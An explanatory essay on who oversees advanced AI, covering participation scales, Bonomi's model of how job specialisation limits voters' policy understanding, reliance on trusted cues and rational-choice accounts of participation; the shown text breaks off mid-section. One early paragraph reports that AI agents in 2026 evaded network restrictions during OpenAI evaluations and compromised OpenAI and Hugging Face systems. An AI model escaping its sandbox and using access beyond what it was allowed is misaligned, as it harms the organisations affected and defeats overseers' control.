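# Who takes part in overseeing advanced AI: companies, experts and the public

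## What overseeing advanced AI involves and how people can take part

Overseeing advanced AI means finding out what the systems and their makers do, judging it against a standard, and being able to change it. Advanced AI, which many researchers call frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best. It sorts the risks that need watching into four groups: deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, harmful behaviour that nobody intended, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

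Taking part in oversight means doing anything meant to inform, judge or change how people build, use or govern advanced AI. An engineer who objects to a release takes part, and so does a resident who votes on a data centre.

### Three steps, and who can act at each

The division into three steps comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop in which someone observes the state of a system, compares it with what they intended, and intervenes when the two differ. A thermostat performs all three steps itself, but in advanced AI they are divided among different groups. Companies build the systems and make decisions about them, independent evaluators examine them and warn of problems, and governments regulate them, but only within their own borders. The intervention must also come early enough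 to prevent the damage.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) lists nine kinds of actor with some influence over AI companies, including managers, workers, investors, the media and governments. The main ones have different opportunities to use that influence at each step.

| Who | Getting information | Judging it | Changing what happens |
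|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Test their own models, keep logs | Compare results with their own safety policies | Delay, restrict or withdraw a system |
| Their technical staff | Notice faults early, report or leak them | Challenge decisions from inside | Refuse work, organise, resign |
| Companies that use AI | Record how often staff overrule a system | Question suppliers before signing | Refuse to buy, switch a system off |
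| Outside evaluators and academics | Test models, by contract or through public access | Publish findings | Advise and warn, seldom more |
| Governments | Demand reports, investigate | Set legal standards | Legislate, attach conditions to purchases |
| Investors | Put questions to management | Weigh the risk to their money | Vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell, sue |
| Members of the public | Use the products, follow the news | Comment on proposals, sit on panels | Vote, campaign, stop buying |

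Even the company best placed to understand its AI systems can have the relevant information and misjudge it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

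Judging also requires a standard, and choosing one partly depends on values. Tests can show whether a model helps people write malicious software, but not how much of that risk is worth accepting for the sake of the model's other uses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against their own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Someone has to write these standards before auditors can apply them.

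Outsiders have the least power at the last step. At most AI laboratories, they can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in finding a gap there. But Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of several evaluation organisations, describe a similar dependence on developers. They write that when a developer lets evaluators see non-public information, it does so under a one-off contract and can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

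Outsiders who have changed a company's conduct have often combined several channels. Google employees leaked information to the press about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, and after the press reports, employees signed an open letter against it. Google's management then withdrew from the project. In the case of police use of facial recognition, research by nonprofit organisations encouraged activism among workers and investors, which, together with the protests of 2020, pushed several competing companies to change their practices. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute does not rank the channels by effectiveness, but it notes that management is often especially influential.

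### Why the starting point is unequal

Companies make nearly all advanced AI systems. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at nearly 90 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the share for 2025 at 91.6 percent. Of the 95 models it counts, 87 came from industry, one from academia, and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so small changes from year to year mean little, but the gap between industry and academia is too large to depend on such details.

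A model's developer also decides what others learn about it. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without the training code, and only four with open-source training code. For several of their most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the amount of data or the length of training. An outside researcher can still prompt such a model and record its answers, but cannot repeat the training or fully check a claim about safety. Brundage and colleagues ask for deep access for auditors rather than full publication, because they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

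Governments have the authority that companies lack, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation writes that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." A legislature can forbid the release of a model with some dangerous ability, but it may then depend on the developer to learn whether a given model has that ability. The general public is affected by the results but lacks this information and has little authority between elections.

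### Being heard and having power

People who organise public engagement have a standard scale for how much influence they offer. This spectrum, published by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), has five levels, each with a promise to the public. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, a guide for agency staff, explains what each level commits an organisation to. The scale developed around public agencies, but it fits companies too.

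- Inform: the organisation gives people balanced information and promises to keep them informed. In September 2026 a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had established published a brief on the OpenAI incident. Readers learned what had happened, and had no decision to influence.
- Consult: the organisation asks for views at set points, and promises to listen and to report what difference the views made. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and took public comments for six weeks.
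- Involve: the organisation works with people throughout, with discussion in both directions. Australia went part of the way in its 2023 consultation on responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, report that the government held eleven roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants alongside its call for written submissions.
- Collaborate: people help to frame the options, and the organisation promises to adopt their advice as far as possible. The nearest AI case is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in 2023 in which Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and evaluate principles for a model to follow. According to Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, Anthropic trained a research model on a slightly edited version and used one clause in training a model that it deployed.
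- Empower: the public decides and the organisation carries the decision out. On 3 November 2026 American voters settled 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings whose computers train and run AI, and favoured limits in 40 of them. The results included five complete bans, as Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says that informing people gives them no opportunity to participate, and that empowering them is "often not an option" because agencies generally may not delegate their decisions. People gain power over a decision only at the empower level. At the levels from consult to collaborate, they may have a great deal of contact with the decision-maker, but the decision-maker still decides.

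A ballot does not always give voters the power to decide. Nine of the 40 data centre results came from non-binding questions, and the binding measures governed land, zoning and tax incentives. In Grove City, Ohio, voters won the right to approve or refuse any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water a day. They gained no say over which model a company trains there or what that model may do.

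Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale for the upper end, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 the organisation decides alone, and at level 1 a democratic process advises it. At level 2 the process's decision takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. At level 3 the organisation has no veto. At level 4 the process starts automatically when a stated condition arises, so the organisation no longer chooses whether to ask. At level 5 the participants also control the rules of the process.

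Level 4 matters more than it may seem to. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out that when a company runs an exercise, it chooses the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible. It can leave out matters that are contentious or would hurt its business. They conclude that the public also needs ways to challenge decisions that no company has invited comment on. People can do this only if they are able to organise, power inside the company is divided, and there are sources of information the company does not control.

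Giving participants more power is not always better. IAP2 treats all its levels of participation as legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to the output of a badly informed or unrepresentative process can lock in a poor decision.

### How much say non-experts should have

Those who want experts to lead stress competence and speed. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out their arguments that majorities do not settle scientific questions, that popular accounts exaggerate both the dangers and the promise of AI, and that deliberation moves more slowly than the technology. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) adds that broad participation consumes a lot of resources and overlaps with existing institutions, and proposes making administration more democratic instead of involving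 more people in more decisions. Supporters of participation reply that AI affects nearly everybody, including people who never chose to use it, and that those who bear a risk have a claim to help decide how large it may be. *The participatory turn*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that even a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for quick public input. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) grants that democratising AI may have drawbacks but rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. The two camps are partly answering different questions. Experts have a better claim to judge whether a safety test measures what it should than to decide how much danger other people should accept. The dispute remains because many decisions involve both questions, and a public that cannot follow the evidence may set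 the limits badly.

### Four reasons for not taking part

Most people who could use these channels do not, and indifference is only one of at least four possible reasons. Some people may care more about other matters. Some may not know about the subject, or may not know that anyone has asked for their views. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, models how narrow, specialised jobs can cause such ignorance. Others may think they have no influence and expect nobody to read what they send. Still others may trust regulators, scientists or campaigners to deal with it. Engineers and companies can stay silent for the same reasons. An engineer may assume that the safety team has looked into a problem, and a small firm may leave the rules to its trade association.

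Counting participants cannot separate these causes. Other evidence could:

- For interest, researchers can ask people to rank AI against other issues, and check whether those who ignore AI consultations answer equally demanding ones on other subjects.
- For knowledge, they can tell a randomly chosen half of a group that a consultation is open, explain it in plain words, and see whether that half responds more.
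- For hope of influence, they can put the same question to similar groups, once as advice and once as a binding decision.
- For trust, they can ask people whom they expect to handle the problem, and watch what those people do after that body visibly fails. Someone who stayed out from trust should then stir; someone with no interest should not.

Most of the existing evidence is less clear. Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, Colombia and the United States did not publicise their AI consultations widely, so the low response there is poor evidence of indifference. The data centre votes do not prove that people turn out when the result is binding, because state legislative elections took place on the same day and many voters would have been at the polls anyway.

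The causes also reinforce one another. People who expect to have no influence have little reason to study AI, and in a survey they will then seem only to lack knowledge. A leaflet would teach them something about AI but wouldn't give them a reason to write in.

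## How specialised work divides political understanding

Some people stay out of AI oversight because they do not understand the questions, and one explanation is that their work is specialised. Most jobs in a modern economy reward deep knowledge of a narrow subject. A person can be excellent at such a job and still be poorly prepared to judge a policy that involves several fields.

### Adam Smith's two accounts

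In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish economist Adam Smith separately discussed how the division of labour affects output and how it affects people. The opening chapter of Book I, *Of the Division of Labor*, describes a small pin factory where ten men shared about eighteen operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. An untrained man working alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. Smith attributed the gain to practice at a single task, time saved by not switching tasks, and machines invented by people who attend to one operation all day.

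Book V, *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, considers the same worker as a citizen. Smith writes that people's understandings are "necessarily formed by their ordinary employments". A man who repeats one or two simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes "altogether incapable of judging" the larger interests of his country. Hunters and shepherds do better because their varied work keeps them inventive, and each can form a tolerable opinion of how the chiefs govern. Each job in a commercial society has little variety, but there is an almost infinite variety of occupations, and the few people with the leisure to compare them develop unusually broad minds. Smith doubted that this would contribute much to good government unless they happened to hold the right positions.

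Adam Smith thought the problem serious in free countries, where the government's safety depends on what ordinary people think of its conduct. As a remedy, he proposed that the public help pay for parish schools that taught reading, writing and accounts, with some geometry and mechanics instead of a smattering of Latin. He also wanted people to pass an examination before they could set up a trade in a town.

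Smith blames monotony, an explanation that fits a pin-maker much better than a chip designer or a tax lawyer, whose work is narrow but hard. He noticed that scholars were specialising too, and considered this a gain for science. Bonomi starts from the same tension but drops the idea that narrow work dulls the mind. In his model, specialists are as capable as anyone else, and the only problem is that each knows one part of a system whose parts interact.

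### From the job to what a worker knows

Bonomi's running example is a port. A customs specialist needs to know inspection procedures, and a terminal operator needs to know how to load and unload ships. Somebody also has to know that a delay at customs ties up a berth and disrupts rail departures. If a few coordinators handle these connections, everyone else can concentrate on a narrower job.

Every worker in the model has the same fixed amount of knowledge, which she can put into one field or spread over several. Firms need workers to carry out the parts of a job and to make those parts fit together. In an economy with three equally important fields, a unit of output takes 1 unit of single-field work, 1/2 a unit of work that combines two fields, and 1/6 of a unit of work that combines all three.

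Combining fields is slow, because the worker has to switch between bodies of knowledge and work out what they jointly imply. The burden ℓ is the labour that one unit of work takes, and it rises by κ with each added field. With κ = 1/2, ℓ is 1 for one field, 1.5 for two and 2 for three. The economy then needs this much labour per unit of output:

- specialists: 1 × 1 = 1
- two-field workers: 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75
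- full coordinators, who cover all three fields: 1/6 × 2 = 0.33

The total is 2.083, so specialists are 48 percent of workers, two-field workers 36 percent and full coordinators 16 percent. Output per worker is 1 divided by 2.083, or 0.48.

Bonomi proves that this arrangement maximises a firm's output. The firm does only as much coordination as it must at each level and hands the rest down to people with narrower jobs. Each worker's knowledge must also match her job exactly, because anything she knows beyond the job takes the place of something the job needs.

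### From what a worker knows to how candidates behave

The same people then vote on policy issues. Like a job, each issue needs knowledge from one or more fields. The share of the needed knowledge that comes from field k is u_k, and the share of a voter's own knowledge in that field is s_k. Her fit with the issue, β(s,u), is the smallest ratio s_k/u_k among the fields the issue needs. Her policy understanding, or how accurately she can tell a better policy from a worse one, is β divided by ℓ, the burden of combining as many fields as the issue needs.

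A voter's fit is her smallest ratio, so it is set by her weakest field. On an issue that draws equally on all three fields, a specialist has ratios of 3, 0 and 0, so her fit is 0. A two-field worker also has a fit of 0. A full coordinator has a ratio of 1 in every field, so her fit is 1, but the burden of 2 reduces her understanding to 1/2.

On single-field issues, the coordinator has no such advantage. The specialist fully understands issues in her own field and nothing of the other two, so her understanding averages 1/3 if the three are equally common. The coordinator understands a third of each issue, which gives the same average. Bonomi proves that in any efficient hierarchy, every level has the same average understanding of a single-field issue, and broader workers have an advantage only when an issue combines fields. Within their own field, specialists understand more, so a customs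 officer is a better judge of an inspection rule than the person who runs the port.

Average understanding across all voters, B, matters because candidates respond to it. Two candidates who want office choose how much effort to put into designing good policy, and that effort is a burden to them. Better policy would benefit everybody equally, but voters misjudge the difference between the two platforms, and their error is larger the less they understand. If one candidate works twice as hard as the other, she gets about 56 percent of the vote when every issue on the agenda involves a single field, but only about 51 percent when every issue needs all three, because 84 percent of voters are then in effect choosing at random.

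Each candidate adds effort until the extra votes it wins equal its extra cost. When both candidates exert effort e, a little more effort wins votes at the rate B/(4e). Bonomi sets the cost of effort at (ε/4)e^(1/ε), so the extra votes and extra cost are equal at e = B^ε. The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the quality of policy responds to voters' understanding. The table uses ε = 1/2 as an illustration.

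| | Share of workers | One-field issues | Two-field issues | Three-field issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 48% | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-field workers | 36% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Full coordinators | 16% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Average understanding, B | | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Candidates' effort, e | | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

B on the three-field issue is 0.16 × 1/2 = 0.08, and effort halves from about 0.58 to 0.28. The columns differ only in the kind of issue, since the voters in each are the same people with the same jobs and the same total knowledge.

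Two assumptions make this result more extreme than it would be in reality. Voters in the model know only what their jobs have taught them, and if they know nothing about one field an issue requires, their knowledge of the others doesn't help. Even a little outside knowledge changes the result. A specialist who kept four fifths of her knowledge in her own field and split the last fifth between the other two would go from 0 to 0.15 on the three-field issue. School and the news presumably give many people some such outside knowledge, but Bonomi leaves open how far this makes up for narrow work. Better-informed voters also may not improve welfare in every setting. The candidates in his model do not differ in ability, and he notes that the effect on welfare can differ when elections also serve to pick able politicians.

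### Why wages do not pay for civic knowledge

The specialist who moved a fifth of her knowledge elsewhere would also do her job a fifth more slowly, and an employer who pays for finished work would pay her accordingly. In return the electorate would gain one slightly better judge among millions. She bears the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit, so nobody has a private reason to learn this way. Economists call such an effect an externality. (Staying uninformed because one vote changes so little is rational ignorance, an older idea that applies to reading the news as much as to choosing a trade.)

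The same reasoning applies to firms. Bonomi proves that only organisations that use the least labour per unit of output can survive competition, whatever their effect on voters' understanding. This holds even if workers own the firm and care about good government, because a small group of them could always leave, set up a more efficient firm and share the extra income. Their departure would have almost no effect on elections.

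If every issue falls within a single field, all workers understand the same amount on average, and no reorganisation would improve on the way firms organise work. As more issues cut across fields, the gap widens between what firms choose and what would be best for citizens.

### More coordinators or broader training

A society could raise B by having more people do coordinating work or by cross-training specialists, which means teaching them about other fields while leaving their jobs narrow. Both reduce output. In the three-field example, the two methods can be compared directly when each raises labour per unit of output from 2.083 to 2.333, which lowers output by about 11 percent.

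If firms give all the two-field work to full coordinators, the share of workers who are full coordinators rises from 16 to 57 percent, and B on three-field issues rises from 0.08 to 0.29. If every specialist instead moves a fifth of her knowledge into the other two fields, B rises only to 0.15. Coordinators use their broad knowledge on the job, whereas cross-trained specialists are slowed down by theirs. With ε = 1/2 and an agenda of only three-field issues, the switch to coordinators raises welfare despite the lost output, according to Bonomi's measure, which adds private income and the value of public services.

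He proves the general version for the case where all fields are equally important, the agenda treats them alike, and the burden ℓ rises in equal steps. Under those conditions, for any given loss of output, adding coordinators produces at least as much average understanding as cross-training. Having 57 percent of the workforce coordinate everything is not realistic. That figure results from assuming that every issue requires every field.

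The ranking can reverse when politicians can choose who benefits. For example, a port expansion raises capacity for the whole region, but its access roads, contracts and permits favor particular groups. Let f be the share of public services that candidates can target this way. Candidates direct more of this share to people whose votes respond to it, and those are the people who understand policy best. In the model, each group's targeted spending per person is proportional to its understanding of policy.

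Suppose half the issues need one field and half need all three. Full coordinators then have an understanding of 0.42 and everyone else 0.17, so coordinators receive two and a half times as much targeted spending per head. This is wasteful because an extra pound benefits people less when they already receive a lot. Welfare therefore depends on whose understanding rises, not just on the average. With ε = 1/2 and f = 0.4, a small improvement in a specialist's understanding adds about twice as much to welfare as the same improvement in a coordinator's. With f = 0, both improvements add the same amount.

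Cross-training can then be justified because it reaches the people who would otherwise lose out. Bonomi shows that when f is no greater than ε, at least one best arrangement keeps jobs narrow while allowing workers to know more than their jobs require. In his three-field example, the best arrangement cross-trains everyone below the full coordinators, but in other cases no cross-training is needed. The policy lesson, which is close to Smith's, is that people can have a broad education without giving up specialised jobs.

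### Why informed groups may keep their analysis to themselves

Having the people who understand an issue explain it to everyone else would be easier than changing jobs, but Bonomi asks whether they would want to. He supposes that a group has an analysis that anyone can verify, that takes no money or effort to share, and that would raise average understanding from B to B′. The group would gain (ε − f) × log(B′/B) from sharing it.

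The ε part is the informed group's benefit from better policy, since candidates work harder when other voters judge them more accurately. The f part is its loss, since those voters now compete for targeted spending. If sharing the analysis would double B and ε = 1/2, the group gains 0.17 when a quarter of services are targetable and loses 0.17 when three quarters are. Whenever f exceeds ε, the group prefers to keep the analysis to itself, even though sharing is free.

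The same trade-off limits a proposal to give knowledgeable people more votes. If politicians cannot target spending at all, then in the model it is best to give all voting power to those who understand most. Once f exceeds ε, it is best to give them less than an equal vote, because their understanding already attracts money to them. The case for letting experts lead on AI policy therefore depends on how much they, or their employers, stand to gain from its details. However, the formula covers voters competing for public money, not the commercial reasons AI companies also have for withholding technical information.

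### What happens when AI does part of the work

In the model, AI takes over work, and people move into the remaining jobs and learn what those jobs require. The effect on voters depends on which jobs AI takes. This example again starts from 2.083 units of human labour per unit of output, and AI replaces 1/6 of a unit, either among full coordinators or among specialists. All issues here need three fields, and ε is again 1/2.

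| | Before AI | AI replaces coordinators | AI replaces specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour per unit of output | 2.083 | 1.917 | 1.917 |
| Output | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Full coordinators' share of workers | 16% | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Average understanding, B | 0.08 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Candidates' effort | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Public services (output × effort) | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.154 |

Output rises by almost 9 percent whether AI replaces coordinators or specialists. When AI replaces coordinators, understanding nearly halves, and public services become about 20 percent worse than before AI because candidates take less care over how they spend a larger budget. When AI replaces specialists, services improve by about 13 percent.

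If AI saves as much labour on broad work as on specialist work, a firm has no reason to prefer either use. Under Bonomi's Theorem 5, if AI saves slightly more labour on the broadest work, firms put all their AI there, even though using it on specialist work would leave citizens better off. If AI replaced 1 percent more labour among coordinators than among specialists, firms would use it on coordinators, even though this would raise their output by less than a tenth of 1 percent. As AI's advantage on broad work shrinks, the firm's gain approaches zero, but the loss of understanding does not. The theorem holds when that advantage is small, each group has enough work to absorb all the available AI, and everyone benefits equally from good policy.

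If AI is much better at coordination than at narrow tasks, the extra output could outweigh the loss. Which work AI replaces most cheaply is an empirical question, as Bonomi says, and he does not try to answer it in his paper. The model also leaves out the possibility that a voter asks a chatbot to explain a bill. That could raise her understanding whatever her job is, provided that the explanation is sound and she has some way of checking that it is.

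### How well the survey evidence supports the model

One of the two model predictions that Bonomi tests against surveys is that people know more about policies close to their own work. He uses 26 questions about parental leave and other family policies from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch household survey. For each question, he uses O*NET, a database of what occupations require, to measure how much of a respondent's occupational knowledge lies in the fields the question draws on. He then compares each person's answers across questions, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Accuracy averages 49 percent, and it is 1.63 percentage points higher when the match between a person's occupational knowledge and the question is one standard deviation closer.

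This design is good at ruling out the explanation that clever or interested people answer everything better and also hold certain jobs. But the effect is small, and the design cannot rule out that people already interested in families chose to work in childcare or social services.

The other prediction is that people who coordinate know more about how a whole system works. The European Central Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey includes eight questions on inflation and the bank's own role, as well as questions about workers' duties. In the 2022 to 2025 waves, workers' accuracy was 2.57 points higher for each of two coordinating duties they had (supervising a team and contributing to investment or strategy decisions). This figure compares different people and adjusts for education, income, financial literacy and many other factors. Comparing the same person in years with different duties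 gives a difference of 1.30 points. Hiring staff and setting prices or wages, which are also responsible tasks, show only small and uncertain effects.

The drop from 2.57 to 1.30 suggests that a good part of the difference between people comes from who gets such duties, not from the duties themselves, though errors in how people report their duties would also shrink the second figure. It is also debatable whether these questions are cross-domain. The European Central Bank's role, for example, is a fact about one institution. If the questions each concern a single field, the model predicts no advantage for coordinators on average, and the result needs another explanation, such as managers reading more financial news.

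Bonomi says that neither association is causal and that neither tests the electoral part of his argument. He can support that part with a study of local newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that where the press covers politicians less, voters know less about them and the politicians do less for their constituents. This supports a link from voters' knowledge to politicians' effort, but it is not evidence about jobs. None of these surveys asked about AI policy.

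The model also doesn't address whether people take part, since everyone in it votes, including those whose choice is no better than a coin toss. It can explain why an electorate judges AI policy badly, but not why somebody would skip a consultation or ignore a campaign. People who know that they don't understand a question may well leave it to others, but that claim needs its own evidence. So does the idea that people learn civic skills at work, such as running a meeting.

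### Whether AI oversight is a cross-domain issue

Bonomi treats AI as a technology that changes jobs and does not discuss voters overseeing it. His argument matters for oversight only if questions about AI require knowledge of several fields at once.

Many political questions about AI seem to require several kinds of knowledge. For example, to judge a rule on whether a company may release a model that is very good at finding software flaws, a voter needs some idea of what a safety test can establish, how attackers and defenders would use the model, what would be lost by delaying the release, and whether a regulator could enforce the rule. A security engineer knows one of these things extremely well. If she knows nothing about regulation, it is surely too harsh to put her understanding of the whole question at zero, as the strict definition of fit does, but she could easily back a rule that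 is technically sound and impossible to enforce.

Even people who build AI products may not fully understand them. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, point out that programmers now assemble software from general-purpose components such as large language models. This lets programmers solve more problems, but arguably leaves them with a weaker grasp of what their systems can do, how to use them safely and what risks may emerge. The researchers call this "specialisation blindness" and think it is an almost unavoidable result of working together on complicated things. They offer an analogy to fast-food franchises but no measurements, so this is a plausible worry rather than a finding. AI companies also divide responsibility among teams, which adds to the difficulty.

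Other questions about AI require knowledge of fewer fields. A resident voting on whether a data centre may draw half a million gallons of water a day can judge much of the question from knowledge of the local supply. Judging a rule that companies must report serious accidents promptly takes little more than a view on fair dealing. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore applies most to oversight of what AI systems can do and when companies may release them. The way people frame a question can also change how much expertise it requires. For example, deciding whether someone other than the company should check an AI system before release requires knowledge of fewer fields than deciding whether to release it.

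People can specialise by political issue as well as by job. Elliott (2020), in *Democracy's Pin Factory*, reverses Smith's image and argues that democracies decide better when citizens specialise in this way. Groups of people who follow one subject closely, which he calls issue publics, divide up the thinking and give many average citizens an advantage over a few very clever ones. *A defense of specialized citizenship* answers the objection that people who decide on the basis of a single issue are short-sighted. It argues that doing so is permissible when the issue touches a person's deepest commitments, and that the different specialists may balance out across a whole society.

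This is compatible with Bonomi's model, because the two kinds of specialist know different things. Someone who follows AI policy as a private interest picks up some computer science, law and economics, and so becomes a small-scale coordinator for that issue. The weakness is that a group of such people forms only if they are interested enough to join, and the wage system does not help them do so.

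### Voters who rely on someone else's judgement

Voters may not need to understand a policy if they can find someone trustworthy who does. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins's book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) makes this argument, which is the best-known reply to worries about ignorant electorates. In slides on their model, Lupia (2004) describes a voter who has to choose between two options and hears a speaker call one "better" or "worse". The speaker may be lying, and the voter is unsure what he knows and wants. Without outside conditions, the speaker can persuade the voter only if she thinks he is knowledgeable and shares her interests. Three outside conditions can make up for a lack of either: a chance that someone will verify the claim, a penalty for lying, or something the speaker visibly gives up to make the claim.

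If a reliable cue of this kind let every voter borrow a full coordinator's judgement, B in the three-field example would rise from 0.08 to 0.5. But such cues may not exist for AI. The people who know most about advanced models tend to work for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access, so voters have reason to question whether they share the public's interests. Verification is weak as long as developers influence what outside evaluators may test and publish. Visible sacrifices are easier to find. On Lupia's account, an engineer who publicly gives up a well-paid job to warn about a model should be more persuasive for it, though she may still be wrong. In Lupia's model, persuasion depends on what voters perceive, and a confident, friendly speaker can seem knowledgeable without being so.

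Elections work partly through longer chains of trust. Landa and Pevnick's *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy* describes representatives who specialise in a subject without doing research in it. They learn enough to question the technical experts, and colleagues who share their values defer to them, so voters can hold the experts accountable through these representatives. In Bonomi's terms, a legislature can employ a few coordinators on behalf of everyone else.

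The chain of accountability still has to end with non-experts. Bendor and Swistak, in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that a system of performance reviews in which every individual and group is accountable must also be democratic. Stanford GSB's *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* explains that societies cannot keep adding experts to review the experts, so those at the top would end up reviewing only each other and could protect one another. Voters at the end of the chain can judge a policy by its results, which is easier than judging it in advance. This works for potholes and inflation but less well for rare and severe AI risks, because several years without an accident could mean either good oversight or luck.

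Central banks are hard to hold to account, even though they are public bodies with a legal mandate. *Limits of Transparency* (2021) finds three obstacles: their staff are specialised, their knowledge is inaccessible to outsiders, and the experts who could check them may be biased or have conflicts of interest. All three apply to AI developers, which are private and can also keep the information itself secret.

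Some of these gaps come from how institutions are designed. *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* argues that democracies have long asked citizens to trust others while giving them little help in deciding whom to trust. It proposes that small groups of ordinary citizens study an issue and then serve as a trusted source of information for everyone else. Such a group has no product to sell, which addresses the concern about conflicts of interest, and it can question specialists from several fields together. But it also relies on others for its knowledge, and according to the paper, these groups can only be expected to narrow the gap between what complex societies demand of citizens and what citizens can judge for themselves.

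## Why some take part and others leave it to them

Someone deciding whether to write to a regulator, vote or join a protest can weigh what the act is likely to achieve against what it costs. Political scientists write this comparison as a formula. A person acts if

p × G + D > C

G is what she gains if her side wins, and p is how much her own act raises the chance of winning. D is what she gets from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty. C is the time, money and trouble the act takes. Riker and Ordeshook developed the formula for elections in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), but it fits any act whose success depends on what many people do. Nobody has to do the sum consciously. The formula implies only that more people will act when p, G or D rises or C falls.

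### A company and a hundred million citizens

In this example with invented numbers, a government is considering a safety rule that would cost an AI company $500 million. By spending $2 million on lobbying, the company can cut the chance that the rule passes by one percentage point. This lowers its expected cost by $5 million, so the company lobbies even if it feels no duty to take part.

The rule would also benefit a hundred million citizens by $20 each, or $2 billion in all, which is four times what the company would lose. Sending the government a comment takes a citizen three hours and raises the chance of the rule passing by one in ten million. Her expected gain is $20 divided by ten million, or $0.000002. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the comment costs her $60, which is thirty million times her expected gain, so nobody would write for the gain alone.

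Even people who are very afraid of advanced AI have little selfish reason to spend an evening on a consultation. Suppose a citizen is certain that the rule would save her life, which she values at $10 million. If her response has a one in 10 million chance of changing the outcome, her expected gain from writing is only $1.

### Rational ignorance and free riding

The economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to knowledge in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), where he called it rational for citizens to remain ignorant when they would gain so little from learning more. Studying a policy helps a citizen only by making her more likely to back the right side. If she guesses, her vote or comment is as likely to do harm as good, so its expected value is zero. If study makes her right nine times out of ten, the expected value rises to 0.8 × p × G (a 0.9 chance of helping minus a 0.1 chance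 of harming). With the numbers above, that is less than two millionths of a dollar for what may be many hours of reading.

A sense of duty does not necessarily solve this problem, because someone who votes out of duty has fulfilled it once she votes, even if she has read nothing about the candidates' AI policies. People who already know the subject from their jobs need much less study, but there are few of them.

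Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about the other half of the problem, why people who know what they want may still leave the work to others. In the example, each comment is a good investment for the citizens as a group. It takes $60 of the writer's time and adds one ten-millionth to the chance of a $2 billion gain, which is worth $200. If 100,000 people wrote, they would cancel out the company's lobbying. Their time would cost $6 million, and the citizens together would gain $20 million. But each writer would give up $60 of time and receive only 20 cents of that gain, the same as everyone who didn't write. This is a collective action problem, and those who benefit without contributing are free riders.

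Small groups can deal with free riders more easily. If the $500 million loss fell equally on ten companies, the lobbying would be worth $500,000 to each of them, so none would spend $2 million on it alone. But ten companies can agree to pay $200,000 each, and they will notice if one of them doesn't. If one of the ten stood to lose $300 million, it would pay for the whole campaign, even though the others would benefit too. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A hundred million citizens cannot make such a deal, and Olson argued that large groups usually need to offer their members something that outsiders do not get, such as insurance or legal help.

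Olson expected small groups with a lot at stake to get their way too often, at the expense of large groups whose members each have little at stake. This is the reverse of the old worry that in a democracy the majority will oppress the minority.

### Why millions of people act anyway

Taken literally, this argument implies that hardly anyone would vote or protest. Yet millions of people vote in national elections, where p is also tiny, and some join protests that are far more burdensome than a trip to the polling station. Riker and Ordeshook started from this puzzle. Earlier theorists had tried to explain political behaviour as rational choice but concluded that voting, the most basic political act, was irrational.

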